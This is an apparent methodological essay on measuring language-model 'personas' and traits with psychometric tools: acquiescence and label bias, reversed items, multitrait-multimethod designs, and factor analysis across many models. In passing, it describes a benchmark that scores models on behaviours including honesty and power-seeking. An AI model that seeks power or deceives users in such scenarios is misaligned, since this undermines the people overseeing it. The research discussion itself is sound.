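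Instruments with a larger share of reversed items had lower average correlations between items, and this relationship was much stronger in models (r = −0.95) than in people (r = −0.41). On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' average inter-item correlation was 0.61 and α was 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally count as excellent. On balanced instruments, the models' average fell to nearly zero, while people's answers remained consistent. The pattern held in ten variations of the procedure, including reading token probabilities instead of generated answers, with correlations from −0.83 to −0.95.

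On one task α was −0.52, although a share of variance cannot be negative. The response model predicts negative values of α when there is bias and no trait, because more than half of all pairs in a short balanced instrument consist of one forward and one reversed item. For example, with ten items, five of them reversed, and bias making up 30% of the variance of an answer, α would be −0.48.

The correction for attenuation doesn't protect against response bias, because it removes only independent noise and α counts a steady bias as signal. Repeating a questionnaire doesn't help either. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven instruments five times each in Chinese and English, and reports structured profiles specific to each model. But a stable response bias would also recur across the five runs, and Meyer and colleagues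 found that biases are stable within a model. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared 37 models with Lithuanian employees and warned that when model answers are too consistent with each other, reliability statistics look better than the human data would justify.

### The same design for answer probabilities

A residual needs no personality inventory, only two versions of a question in which a different label carries the trait-consistent answer. Let r₁ be the residual for the cautious answer when it is option A, and r₂ the residual for the same answer when it is option B. The target is the same in both versions. Then

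lean = (r₁ + r₂)/2 and label bias = (r₁ − r₂)/2.

The sum now gives the trait because both residuals are already scored towards caution, like items after flipping. For the same reason, a positive covariance between r₁ and r₂ across models now means that real leans vary more than label biases. A model that gives the cautious answer a probability of 0.70 when it is labelled A and 0.46 when it is labelled B, against a target of 0.50, has a lean of +0.08 and a label bias of +0.12. *BayesBench* (2026) applies this arithmetic to coin predictions, using one prompt where A means heads and another where A means tails.

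As with the census questions, a model that picks the same letter almost regardless of content averages close to 0.50 over the two versions. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) points out that such a model looks the same as a neutral one. The analyst should report the label bias beside every lean and decide in advance how large that bias can be before the context counts as uninformative.

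Averaging log odds instead of probabilities can recover some of the lean that label bias hides. Suppose a model's lean adds 0.5 to the log odds of the cautious answer, and its label bias adds 4 when that answer is labeled A and subtracts 4 when it is labeled B. The probabilities are 0.989 and 0.029, which average 0.509, so the lean appears to be less than 0.01. The log odds are 4.5 and −3.5, which average 0.5, and without label bias that lean would have produced a residual of +0.12. This method requires exact token probabilities, because a few hundred sampled answers can't reliably distinguish 0.989 from 0.995.

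Reversing the options changes both the letter and the position of each answer, and the work on census questions found that models can respond to either. The two effects can be separated with four versions of each question, in which the cautious answer comes first or second and is labelled A or B. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) keeps each answer's text in place and moves only the labels. One of its models, Laya, barely changed its choices when two letters were swapped (a total-variation distance of 0.026), but changed them more when the labels were words such as "rich" and "poor" (0.129). Labels should therefore be unrelated in meaning to the content.

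Rating scales allow a similar swap. When Williams and colleagues flipped the response scale for half of their samples, the average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 differed by about 0.20 between the two directions. But flipping the scale for every item would not have fixed the reliability results, because a preference for high numbers would still push all items the same way, towards disagreement instead of agreement. Flipping it for half the items would make the preference push half towards agreement and half towards disagreement, which would separate its effect from the trait's. Meyer and colleagues propose this as an easier substitute for rewriting items, and note that it is untested. It should work for a preference for numbers or positions, but testing for a preference for the word "agree" still requires reversed content.

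### Agreement as a disposition

One might object that agreeing with everything is itself a stable trait. *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (Messick, 1966) reviewed the case for treating acquiescence in people as a personality variable. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (Wetzel, Ludtke and colleagues, 2016) found that stable differences between respondents explained 49% to 59% of the variance in response styles on a given occasion, and also raised the possibility that these styles are traits. A model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads may therefore be an artifact only in the sense that the questionnaire was meant to measure something else.

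The objection has some force, but if it is right, a disposition to agree should also show up in formats that offer nothing to agree with, such as lotteries or free text. The biases that Meyer and colleagues measured were most stable within one inventory or type of instrument, and less stable between questionnaires and tasks. Some models were above the neutral point and others below it, so a general tendency to please users, acquired in post-training, doesn't explain the biases. So far, they look more like method variance than a common factor.

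Even the direction of models' acquiescence is harder to establish than it seems. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models the same questions about legal texts as a neutral choice ("valid" or "void") and in several yes/no forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" He concludes that in English the models lean towards "no" regardless of what it means. He compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times a model chose the second option in the neutral form. This is the wrong baseline for the "disagree" wording, where "no" means accepting the first option.

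The half-sum avoids the problem because it needs no neutral form. In Braun's counts, the share of "yes" answers, averaged over the "agree" and "disagree" wordings of the 3,394 English questions, is 0.49 for GPT-4o and between 0.60 and 0.65 for the other four models. By this measure, GPT-4o hardly leans either way and the other four lean towards "yes". This assumes that the models' answers properly reflected the word "disagree", and they may not have.

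### Misread reversals

Misreading is a serious threat to the sign test as well. A model that overlooks the "not" in "I do not worry" treats a reversed item as a forward one. Its trait then pushes both means in the same direction, and the test counts the trait as bias. If respondents misread a fraction f of the reversed items, the covariance becomes

σ²(b) − (1 − 2f) σ²(θ).

Misreading could therefore produce a positive covariance without any bias, but only if it affected more than half of the reversed items. When Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis without the reversed items that contain negations, the correlations changed by between −0.03 and +0.08, so negation is an unlikely explanation. A weak model might still fail to recognise that keeping one's cool is the opposite of worrying. One could check by asking each model which items describe an anxious person, then repeating the test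 on only the models that sort them correctly.

People misread reversed items too, and *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* lists inattention to the negating word as one cause. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that reversing items is almost never a good way to deal with response bias. *Measuring single constructs by single items* seems closer to the truth. It accepts that balanced keying removes acquiescence completely only under improbable assumptions, such as equal acquiescence on both kinds of item, but considers balance necessary for measuring acquiescence at all. Unequal acquiescence would not easily overturn the result for models. If reversed items drew out only half as much bias as forward ones, the bias term in the covariance would be halved, and the test would understate the bias.

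### Instruments made for people

The trait term also has problems, because many items presuppose a body or a social life, such as "I like to go to parties". *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares such tests to a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may return a number even though the arm has no pulse. If the items mean little to a model, its answers may be mostly bias because nothing else drives them. The low trait share would then be weak evidence of how the same model behaves in settings that do suit it.

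Passing the keying test also doesn't prove that a score reflects a trait. Denying worry and claiming to stay calm are both socially desirable, so a tendency to give desirable answers moves responses to the two item types in opposite directions and ends up in θ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which this tendency shifted models' scores by up to 1.2 standard deviations. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) reduces the tendency by making models choose between equally desirable statements.

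Another check is whether the scores predict anything outside the questionnaire. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the self-reported traits of 12 instruction-tuned models with their behaviour on tasks such as risk-taking and resisting a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

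### Differences between models and the lean of one model

The bias share comes from a correlation across models, so it can't detect a lean that all the models share. Han and colleagues report a possible example. Instruction-tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness than their base versions and about 1 lower on neuroticism.

For a single model, the half-difference still works, with people's answers as the target. If a model averages 3.1 on forward neuroticism items and 3.3 on reversed ones, its trait estimate is 2.9. If people average 2.8 and 3.6, their estimate is 2.6. The model's estimate is therefore 0.3 higher than people's, and both estimates are free of response bias as long as the bias is equal on forward and reversed items. The spread of the differences across items gives a standard error, as the spread across topics did for coin flips.

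Meyer and colleagues tested no base models. There is some reason to expect a different result for them, because Tjuatja and colleagues found that base versions of Llama 2 were more likely than the chat versions to change their answers when a question invited agreement. To test a base model, one would present every item in both keyings and both label orders, and read the probabilities of the answer labels directly. An acquiescent model would favour agreement equally under either label order, whereas a model that prefers a particular letter would favour agreement under one order and disagreement under the other.

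## Crossing topics with framings: separating method variance from a common factor

Reversing items separates a trait from one response bias. But a model's answers can also shift with the instruction, the wording or the symbols that label the options, and any of these could push the residuals on several topics in the same direction. To measure how much of a shared deviation comes from these framing features, an analyst has to vary framings and topics in the same experiment, so that some pairs of contexts share a framing, some share a topic and some share neither.

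### How far the framing moves an answer

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, to 13 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They varied five parts of the prompt, with five versions of each: the person the model was told to answer as (such as a 28-year-old who likes yoga and street photography and puts off reviewing her finances), the wording of that person's description, the instructions, the wording of the item, and the symbols for the answers (1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, or x1 to x5). Combining these in every possible way gives 3,125 prompts per item. They read the probabilities of the five answers directly, so the results contain no sampling noise.

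To compare two sets of answer probabilities, they used the Wasserstein distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a probability of 1 by one step on the scale counts as 1. On a five-point scale it is

W = Σ |P(j) − Q(j)|, over j = 1 to 4,

where P(j) and Q(j) are the probabilities that each distribution gives to answer j or lower. Suppose one prompt produces the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and another produces 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. The cumulative probabilities differ by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.7. Total-variation distance ignores the order of the answers, and would treat a move from 3 to 5 the same as a move from 3 to 4. The Wasserstein distance counts the first as 2 and the second as 1. Like total variation, it has no sign. A model that switches from always answering 3 to answering 1 half the time and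 5 half the time has moved by 2, although its average answer is still 3.

On the Big Five Inventory, the average distance between answers to two prompts about the same item and the same described person ranged from 0.50 in Ministral-3-3B to 1.05 in Qwen3-0.6B. Prompt changes that should not matter therefore moved answers by about half a step to a full step. Larger models were not always more consistent. The distance fell from 0.82 to 0.58 between the smallest and largest Llama models but rose from 0.50 to 0.59 in the Ministral family.

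To divide the variation among the five parts of the prompt, Schwager and colleagues used a form of analysis of variance that needs only distances. The total sum of squares is the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of prompts, divided by the number of prompts. The within-level sum of squares for one part, say the symbols, applies the same formula separately to the prompts that use each symbol set and adds up the results. The share of variation that the part explains is

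share = (total − within) / total.

In the invented example below, the model puts all its probability on one answer each time.

| Described person | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 2 | 3 |
| Person B | 4 | 5 |

The six squared distances add up to 20, so the total is 20/4 = 5. The within-level sum is 1 for the person and 4 for the symbols, which gives shares of 80% and 20%. The artifact share, the part of the explained variation that comes from the wordings, instructions and symbols rather than from the person described, is therefore 20%. If the answers were 2 and 4 for person A but 4 and 2 for person B, the person and symbol shares would both be zero, because the differences between answers would depend only on the combination of person and symbols.

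In most of the models, the instruction and the option symbols affected the answers more than the wording of the item or the description did. The Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and the Llama models to the symbols. In the smallest models, the described person explained almost none of the variation in answers. The person mattered more as models approached 14 billion parameters, but the artifact share still exceeded 50% on some items. On the Short Dark Triad, most models had a median artifact share of 80% to 100%.

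The artifact share compares four parts of the prompt with one, so a share of 50% is less damning than it may appear. If all five parts explained equal amounts, the artifact share would be 80%. The share also depends on how different the five people are. Doubling every difference between them would quadruple their sum of squares and reduce an artifact share of 50% to 20%. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may contain too little about personality to determine the answers, especially on the Short Dark Triad.

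They also acknowledge that nobody can fully verify that two prompts mean the same thing. In one rewording, the woman who puts off reviewing her finances has "financial struggles" and feels economic pressure. One of the five instructions includes a sample question about spending time with others, which might affect answers about sociability. The change to the woman's description is probably a minor problem, because rewording the descriptions moved answers relatively little. The sample question may matter more, because the instructions were one of the two parts of the prompt that affected answers most.

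The study is also limited to small open models, has no human comparison group and never reverses the order of the options. Its variance shares include only the separate effect of each part, although much of the variation comes from combinations of parts.

Whether a framing makes residuals correlate across topics depends on the direction of its effect as much as on its size. If changing digits to letters raises a model's answers on some topics and lowers them on others, with no pattern, it adds scatter to the residuals but no correlation. If the same change raises answers on every topic in some models and lowers them on every topic in others, the residuals will correlate across topics. Schwager and colleagues analysed each item separately with an unsigned distance, so their shares include both cases. Separating them requires signed scores and a comparison between topics.

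### Traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, devised the standard comparison for tests of people. They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can produce consistent differences between people. To separate the two, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and correlates all the measures with each other.

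One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which measured eight traits, including courtesy and honesty, both by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy on the word-association test. The association test was unreliable, at 0.28 for courtesy, but correcting for attenuation still leaves the two correlations far apart, at about 0.91 and 0.27. Most of what the children's scores had in common therefore came from the way classmates rated them.

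Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements for such a matrix:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially.
2. Those correlations should exceed the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method.

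For language models, topics can serve as the traits and framings as the methods. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also treats changes to a prompt as methods when it classifies evaluation metrics. Campbell and Fiske want to show that courtesy is distinct from honesty, so they use correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method as a baseline, and would like them to be near zero. Someone looking for a persona instead expects the corresponding correlations, between different topics in different framings, to be clearly above zero. For example, a model that is cautious about savings in a multiple-choice question should also be cautious about surgery in an open letter.

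### The covariance rules

Let s(m, t, f) be the trait score of model m on topic t under framing f, calculated from residuals as before. Write it as

s(m, t, f) = ν(t, f) + g(m) + a(m, t) + b(m, f) + e(m, t, f).

The baseline ν is the same for all models. The common factor g is the model's lean in every context, a is its particular lean on one topic, b is its response to one framing, and e is specific to that combination of topic and framing and includes sampling noise. The terms g, a, b and e vary between models, each with a mean of zero.

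The baseline does not affect the covariance between two different contexts' scores across models, because it does not vary. Each score has four other terms, so multiplying them out gives 16 products. If the terms are independent of one another, and the effects of different topics and framings are too, every product of two different terms averages zero. The covariance is then the sum of the variances of the terms that appear in both scores.

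| What the two contexts share | Terms in both scores | Expected covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Neither topic nor framing | g | σ²(g) |
| Framing only | g and b | σ²(g) + σ²(b) |
| Topic only | g and a | σ²(g) + σ²(a) |

The average covariance over all pairs that share neither topic nor framing estimates the variance of the common factor. Subtracting this estimate from the average covariance over pairs that share only a framing leaves the method variance, and subtracting it from the average over pairs that share only a topic leaves the topic variance. The smallest design that allows this has two topics and two framings, which gives two pairs of each type.

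Designs with fewer combinations can't separate these components. If a study asks about ten topics in one format, every pair shares a framing, so the covariances estimate σ²(g) + σ²(b). A strong response to the format then can't be distinguished from a persona. Asking about one topic in ten formats gives σ²(g) + σ²(a), which could come from a view about that topic alone. Campbell and Fiske complained that most published studies used only partial designs of these two types.

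The covariances do not need to be corrected for attenuation, although correlations calculated from them do. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a similar decomposition for models that answer questions scored by raters. Three of its seven components do not involve the model, and these correspond to the baseline here.

The rules assume that each topic has its own separate effect. Closely related topics, such as savings and insurance, may share an effect, which would be counted as part of g. Models from one developer are partly copies of one another, so a bootstrap should resample whole families. The rules also assume that g affects every context equally. If some topics express it more strongly than others, the average covariance reflects their average strength, and a topic scored in the wrong direction will cancel part of the result. Unequal shrinkage towards uniform answers is also counted as part of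 g, unless the targets are balanced.

The analyst should average the scores from the original and reversed label orders into one score before crossing topics with framings. Suppose the analyst instead treats the version with the cautious answer at A as one framing and the version with that answer at B as another. A preference for A raises the caution score in the first framing and lowers it in the second, so b has opposite signs and the covariance between the two framings falls below σ²(g), which could hide a real common factor.

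The number of models limits how precisely the analyst can estimate the variance of g. Even if the analyst could measure g perfectly in 25 models, the standard error of its variance would be about 29% of the variance. With the 13 models of Schwager and colleagues, it would be about 41%. Adding topics and framings reduces the other errors but not this one.

With a single model there is no variance between models to estimate, and g(m) is the mean signed residual. Crossing still improves its standard error. With T topics and F framings, the variance of the mean is

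σ²(a)/T + σ²(b)/F + σ²(e)/(TF),

where the variances now describe differences between topics and framings within that model. If the effects of framings have a standard deviation of 0.10, a study with one framing has a standard error of at least 0.10, however many topics it covers. Four framings reduce that minimum to 0.05.

### A matrix over 25 models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a multitrait-multimethod matrix for language models. The study began with 300 questions about assistant behaviors, such as refusing requests or adding unrequested background. It asked 25 models from 17 developers each question 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 questions with agreement scales produced five scales, named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The matrix correlates these with the five traits of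 the Big Five Inventory, which the models also completed.

The largest of the 25 correlations was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion. None was significant after Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of the 25 p-values with 0.05/25 = 0.002. With 25 models, the largest correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be significant. If all the true correlations were zero and the tests were independent, at least one correlation would reach 0.53 about 15% of the time. But the test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the two sets of traits are unrelated.

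The matrix also can't separate traits from methods. In both questionnaires, models describe themselves on the same five-point scale. The study kept the format the same so that it could not explain a difference between the two sets of traits. As a result, all 25 pairs share much of their framing, and under the covariance rules, method variance could contribute to every correlation. It probably contributes to the largest one, between boldness and extraversion. Boldness had few reversed items, and the study scored extraversion only from forward items because the full scale was unreliable, so a tendency to agree would raise both scores.

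The study also tested the 12 behaviours covered by the questions in a second format, using five scenarios per behaviour in which the model chose among four possible replies. Models' scores on the agreement questions and on the scenarios for the same behaviour correlated at −0.07 on average, with a standard error of about 0.06 if the 12 behaviours were independent. If each behaviour is treated as a topic, the rule for pairs that share only a topic gives an expected correlation of σ²(g) + σ²(a). Neither variance can be negative, so if their sum is near zero, both must be small. Five scenarios may not represent a behaviour well, which would weaken the correlation. Still, models answered very consistently within one format, yet their rankings in the two formats were unrelated, as one would expect if the format accounted for most of the differences between them.

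In addition to the questionnaire, the study collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between self-descriptions and these ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings were only moderately reliable, but after correcting for this, four of the five correlations were still between −0.18 and 0.26. The fifth, for verbosity, was 0.40 before correction and 0.71 after, though the interval for the uncorrected value included zero.

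### Methods that every framing shares

Crossing can remove only the method variance that differs between framings. Suppose that every framing in a study is multiple choice, and that models differ in how they respond to multiple choice in general. The framing effect then has two parts:

b(m, f) = c(m) + d(m, f).

Here c is the model's response to multiple choice, and d is its response to the particular version. Two contexts with different topics and framings still share c, so their expected covariance is σ²(g) + σ²(c). The data cannot separate c from g. The same problem arises if every prompt is in English, the analyst always reads the answer from token probabilities, or one judge model scores all the replies.

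Campbell and Fiske recognised this problem and wrote that if two methods overlap, all the correlations between those methods rise together. They could still compare correlations within the same block of the matrix and ask whether two measures of courtesy agreed more than a measure of courtesy and a measure of honesty did. They called this relative validity, and thought it might be all that one could hope for in practice. In our notation, it is the difference between pairs that share only a topic and pairs that share neither topic nor framing, which equals σ²(a) because g and c cancel. Relative validity can therefore show that a model has a distinctive view of surgery, but it can't show the common factor that a persona requires.

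The 25-model study provides some evidence that judge models can be a shared method. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies. On responsiveness, the 25 models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings, while the judges' and people's ratings correlated at 0.59. If a single factor explained all three correlations, with positive loadings x for self-description, y for judges and z for people, the correlations would be xy, xz and yz respectively. The product of xy and yz is y²xz, which cannot exceed xz, so self-descriptions should correlate with people's ratings at 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, at least. The observed 0.18 is lower, which suggests that self-descriptions and judges' ratings share something that people's ratings lack. With only 25 models, however, the interval for the shortfall includes zero.

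Judges' ratings of verbosity also correlated more strongly with the number of words in a reply (0.87) than people's ratings did (0.44). Length did not explain the result for responsiveness, because the link between self-descriptions and judges' ratings remained intact after controlling for length and formatting. In another study, though, a judge that treated long answers as careful could make long-winded models appear cautious on every topic and in every written format.

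### Factor models with method factors

Confirmatory factor analysis can also separate method variance from a common factor, without assuming that each effect is equally strong in every context. The analyst specifies in advance which factors influence which scores, and software estimates the strengths of those influences, or loadings, that best reproduce the observed covariances. In the most direct version, each score depends on one factor for its topic, one for its framing and a remainder specific to that score. Topic factors may correlate with each other, and so may framing factors. A common factor would appear as positive correlations among the topic factors.

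*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this version as a gold standard in concept but not in practice. The software often fails to find a solution or returns negative variances, even with data simulated to fit the model.

When loadings are equal, the covariance between two scores that share neither topic nor framing is the covariance of their topic factors plus the covariance of their framing factors. The data determine only this sum. If it is 0.3, the model fits equally well with 0.3 among the topics and zero among the framings, with the reverse, or with any other split. This is the same problem as with g and c. When loadings differ, the data may favour one split, but the only evidence comes from the differences between loadings, which a small sample estimates poorly.

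Researchers therefore add restrictions to the model. One common version requires the framing factors to be uncorrelated, which assigns the whole covariance to the topics, as the covariance rules do. Another omits the factor for one framing, so any method variance in that framing stays with the topics. A third has no framing factors and lets the remainders of scores with the same framing correlate. Marsh and colleagues report that experts disagree about which version is best.

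Their own proposal is closer to the original matrix. They use several questions for each combination of trait and method, estimate the correlations between the combinations with measurement error removed, and then test Campbell and Fiske's requirements on averages of those correlations. In data from 18,047 school students, covering five traits such as interest and self-concept in five subjects, the correlations averaged 0.43 for the same trait in different subjects, about 0.39 for different traits in the same subject, and 0.15 when neither matched. This approach treats the two dimensions symmetrically, so in a study of language models the estimate of g would be the same whether topics or framings were called the method. But it doesn't remove the effect of a method common to all the measures, and a study of 25 or 50 models has far fewer rows than one of 18,000 students. Averaging covariances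 is probably the better choice for most studies of models.

### Framings that differ enough

The choice of framings matters more than the choice of statistical model, because no analysis of the finished data can separate g from a method that all framings share. Campbell and Fiske describe a continuum from reliability, which is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, to validity, which is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. When methods cannot be completely independent, they recommend varying the materials, the situation, the observers and the scoring.

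By this standard, a prompt that labels the options with digits and one that labels them with letters are hardly different methods. Schwager and colleagues used a five-point agreement scale in English for all their prompts and read every answer from token probabilities. Such small variations suit a study of how much small changes matter, but a test for a persona needs framings that differ in the form of the answer and in how the analyst scores it. To test for caution, the framings might include a choice between two labelled options, a sum of money to divide between a safe and a risky use, a letter of advice that people rate, and the continuation of a story in another language.

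The analyst can also check whether the framings differ enough by comparing pairs of contexts that have different topics. Some pairs have closely related framings, such as two multiple-choice prompts, and others have distant ones, such as a multiple-choice prompt and a letter. If g causes the covariance, the covariance should be about the same in both groups. If it is much lower for distant framings, much of the apparent common factor would be method variance. The covariance for distant framings would then be the better estimate of g's contribution, though it could still include the effect of something even those framings share.

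Measuring a second trait helps identify the common factor. Campbell and Fiske advise researchers to include traits they expect to be unrelated. Suppose the analyst scores every context for caution and, with separate questions, for formality. If a model's caution in one framing predicts its formality in another just as well as it predicts its caution on other topics, the factor is probably something broader than caution, such as general capability.

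Framing variance is harder to interpret in base models, because a framing also indicates who might have written the text. An exam question, a forum post and a doctor's letter come from different kinds of writers, and a pure predictor should change its answers accordingly. Some of a base model's framing variance will therefore be accurate prediction of those differences. This makes a common factor harder to find, but a bias that remained across all three formats would be difficult to attribute to any one kind of writer. A bias shared by most writers in the corpus could still produce it.

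## Two general factors found across many models

With a few topics and framings, an analyst can estimate a common factor from average covariances. Two research teams in 2026 instead scored models on dozens of measures and calculated how much of the variation a single number per model could account for. The answer was nearly half for one team and 60% for the other. A persona could produce such a result, but so could several other things.

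In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires on subjects such as personality, anxiety, coping, values and inner speech. They presented each item in a separate prompt that asked for a single whole number. The neutral version of the prompt told the model only that it was completing a questionnaire. A second version asked for the answers of a typical human, and a third asked about the model's own "functional analog" of whatever the item described.

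The team first found a leading dimension in the answers to each questionnaire and gave every model one score on it, which produced a table of 50 rows and 45 columns. They then applied principal component analysis to the table. Under the neutral prompt, the first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, measured what models do rather than how they describe themselves. They ran 24 models through 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty to power-seeking. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that spends $150 to win a customer who pays $30 a month for two months. If the model objects, the user brings up famous companies that lost money, and later his own credentials. Claude Opus 4.5 judged every conversation on a scale from 1 to 5, using written criteria. In the table of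 each model's average score for each behaviour, the first component, which Petrova and Burden call a general alignment factor, explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%.

Neither team compared the models with a target distribution, but subtracting one would not change any correlation across models.

### What a first component summarises

Principal component analysis usually begins by rescaling each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then finds the weights, with squares summing to 1, that make the weighted sum of the columns vary most between models. That sum is the first component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. The second component is the most variable sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. With K columns, the eigenvalues add up to K, so a component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by K. In Petrova and Burden, the first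 component's share is 22.28/37, or 60.2%.

If every pair of columns had the same correlation r, the first eigenvalue would be

1 + (K − 1)r.

The 37 behaviours correlated at 0.540 on average, which gives 20.4. The observed value is a little higher because the correlations are unequal. The first component is therefore largely a restatement of the average correlation, and so is Cronbach's α:

α = Kr / [1 + (K − 1)r] = (37 × 0.54)/20.44 = 0.978.

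Petrova and Burden describe the size of the first component, the high α and the mostly positive correlations as converging indicators, but all three come from the same table of correlations. With 37 behaviours, an average correlation of only 0.10 would give an α of 0.80, which is the value they report.

Factor analysis, by contrast, models where the correlations come from. In the one-factor model introduced earlier, the correlation between two columns is the product of their loadings. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes this model for AI benchmarks, along with the opposite extreme, in which each benchmark measures a separate ability and no two benchmarks are correlated. When there are many columns and they are strongly correlated, a principal component and a single factor usually rank the language models similarly.

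### Parallel analysis

Even a table of random numbers has a first component, and in a small table it can be large. After centring, 24 rows allow at most 23 eigenvalues above zero. The eigenvalues for 37 columns add up to 37, so those 23 average about 1.6, and the first is the largest. An old rule of thumb keeps any component with an eigenvalue above 1, so it would keep several components here even if the data were pure noise.

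Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces this rule with a comparison to random data. The analyst generates many random tables of the same shape, calculates the eigenvalues of each, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. In Petrova and Burden's table, the first eigenvalue was 22.28, above the threshold of 5.34, and no later component exceeded its threshold.

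Plisiecki and colleagues used parallel analysis within each questionnaire to decide how many dimensions to extract. Their overall first component has an eigenvalue of 21.2 (0.471 × 45), and the second has an eigenvalue of 5.4. Both exceed the threshold of about 4 that a standard approximation gives for random data in a 50 by 45 table, so the questionnaire data contain more than one dimension. For the alignment table, the same approximation gives a threshold of 5.4, close to the simulated 5.34.

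### Shuffling models, and moving families together

Random tables usually contain bell-shaped data, whereas several of the 37 behaviours have scores crowded near the top of the scale. Shuffling the real scores avoids this mismatch. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did so with capability benchmarks. The procedure is:

1. Within one column, randomly reassign the scores to the models.
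2. Do the same in every other column, with a fresh shuffle each time.
3. Calculate the eigenvalues of the shuffled table.
4. Repeat, in Krakauer's case 10,000 times, and take the 95th percentile of each eigenvalue.

Shuffling removes only the link between columns, as in the test for coin flips. With six benchmarks and nine models, Krakauer found a second eigenvalue of 1.49. The old rule would have kept it, but it falls below the threshold of 1.92 from the shuffled tables.

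This procedure treats the models as independent, but they are not. Petrova and Burden's 24 models come from nine providers. Based on a calculation from their published overall scores, differences between providers account for about 85% of the variance between models, compared with about 35% expected by chance for groups of the same sizes. When models from the same provider score alike, a chance match between two unrelated columns of scores can extend to all of that provider's models. Chance correlations are then larger than shuffling the models individually would suggest, so the threshold is too low.

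The remedy is to move each family as a block. The nine providers happen to suit this, since three have four models in the study, three have three and three have one. In each column, the analyst can swap whole blocks between providers with the same number of models, keeping the models within a block in a fixed order. That gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements per column, chosen independently for each of the 37 columns. The shuffled tables keep the resemblance between relatives and break most of the association between behaviours. (Any average difference between the three size groups remains, which makes the test slightly conservative.)

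In the extreme case where each provider's models were exact copies of one another, the table would have only nine independent rows, and the threshold for the first eigenvalue would rise to roughly 10. A first eigenvalue of 8, which passes the ordinary test, would then fall short. The observed value of 22.28 would still exceed the threshold, so family resemblance alone is an unlikely explanation for the alignment factor.

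Rejecting this null shows that scores on different measures are correlated across models, but not why they are, because any shared cause would lead to the same rejection.

### What the questionnaire component measures

Plisiecki and colleagues interpret their component as partly a willingness to claim inner experience and partly socially desirable responding. Three psychology students rated 300 of the items on six properties, without seeing any model's answers. The team then used the ratings to predict how strongly the answers to each item correlated with the component, for the 289 items they could match. Items about inner life had more positive correlations (a standardised coefficient of +0.23, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.41). Items that make a person look good had more negative ones (−0.41, from −0.65 to −0.16). A model that scores high on the component tends to claim feelings and admit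 faults. But the six properties together explained only 22% of the variation in the correlations.

Response bias could account for some of the rest. To further support their reading, Plisiecki and colleagues compared how much the models disagreed about each item under the neutral prompt and when imitating a typical human. They then gave each model a second score that weighted items more heavily the more disagreement dropped, and this score correlated with the component at 0.864. They acknowledge that both scores use the same answers. The weights are also all positive, and the procedure doesn't flip reversed items, so a model that prefers high numbers will get a high score whatever the items are about. Disagreement was typically about 2.5 times as large under the neutral prompt, so most items probably entered the score. Testing whether a plain average of every answer correlates with the component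 just as well would be a useful check.

A preference for high numbers can't be the whole explanation, because it would not make the correlations depend on the items' content. But the direction of the answer scales complicates the item analysis. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations, including "I often act on the spur of the moment", come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales. In its published version, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the models were given that version, those with high scores on the component were agreeing that they are impulsive and easily hurt, just as they agreed with items about overwhelming emotions elsewhere. This would not affect the 47.1%, because reversing a whole questionnaire leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. But the analysis of the students' ratings would have included some items with the wrong sign.

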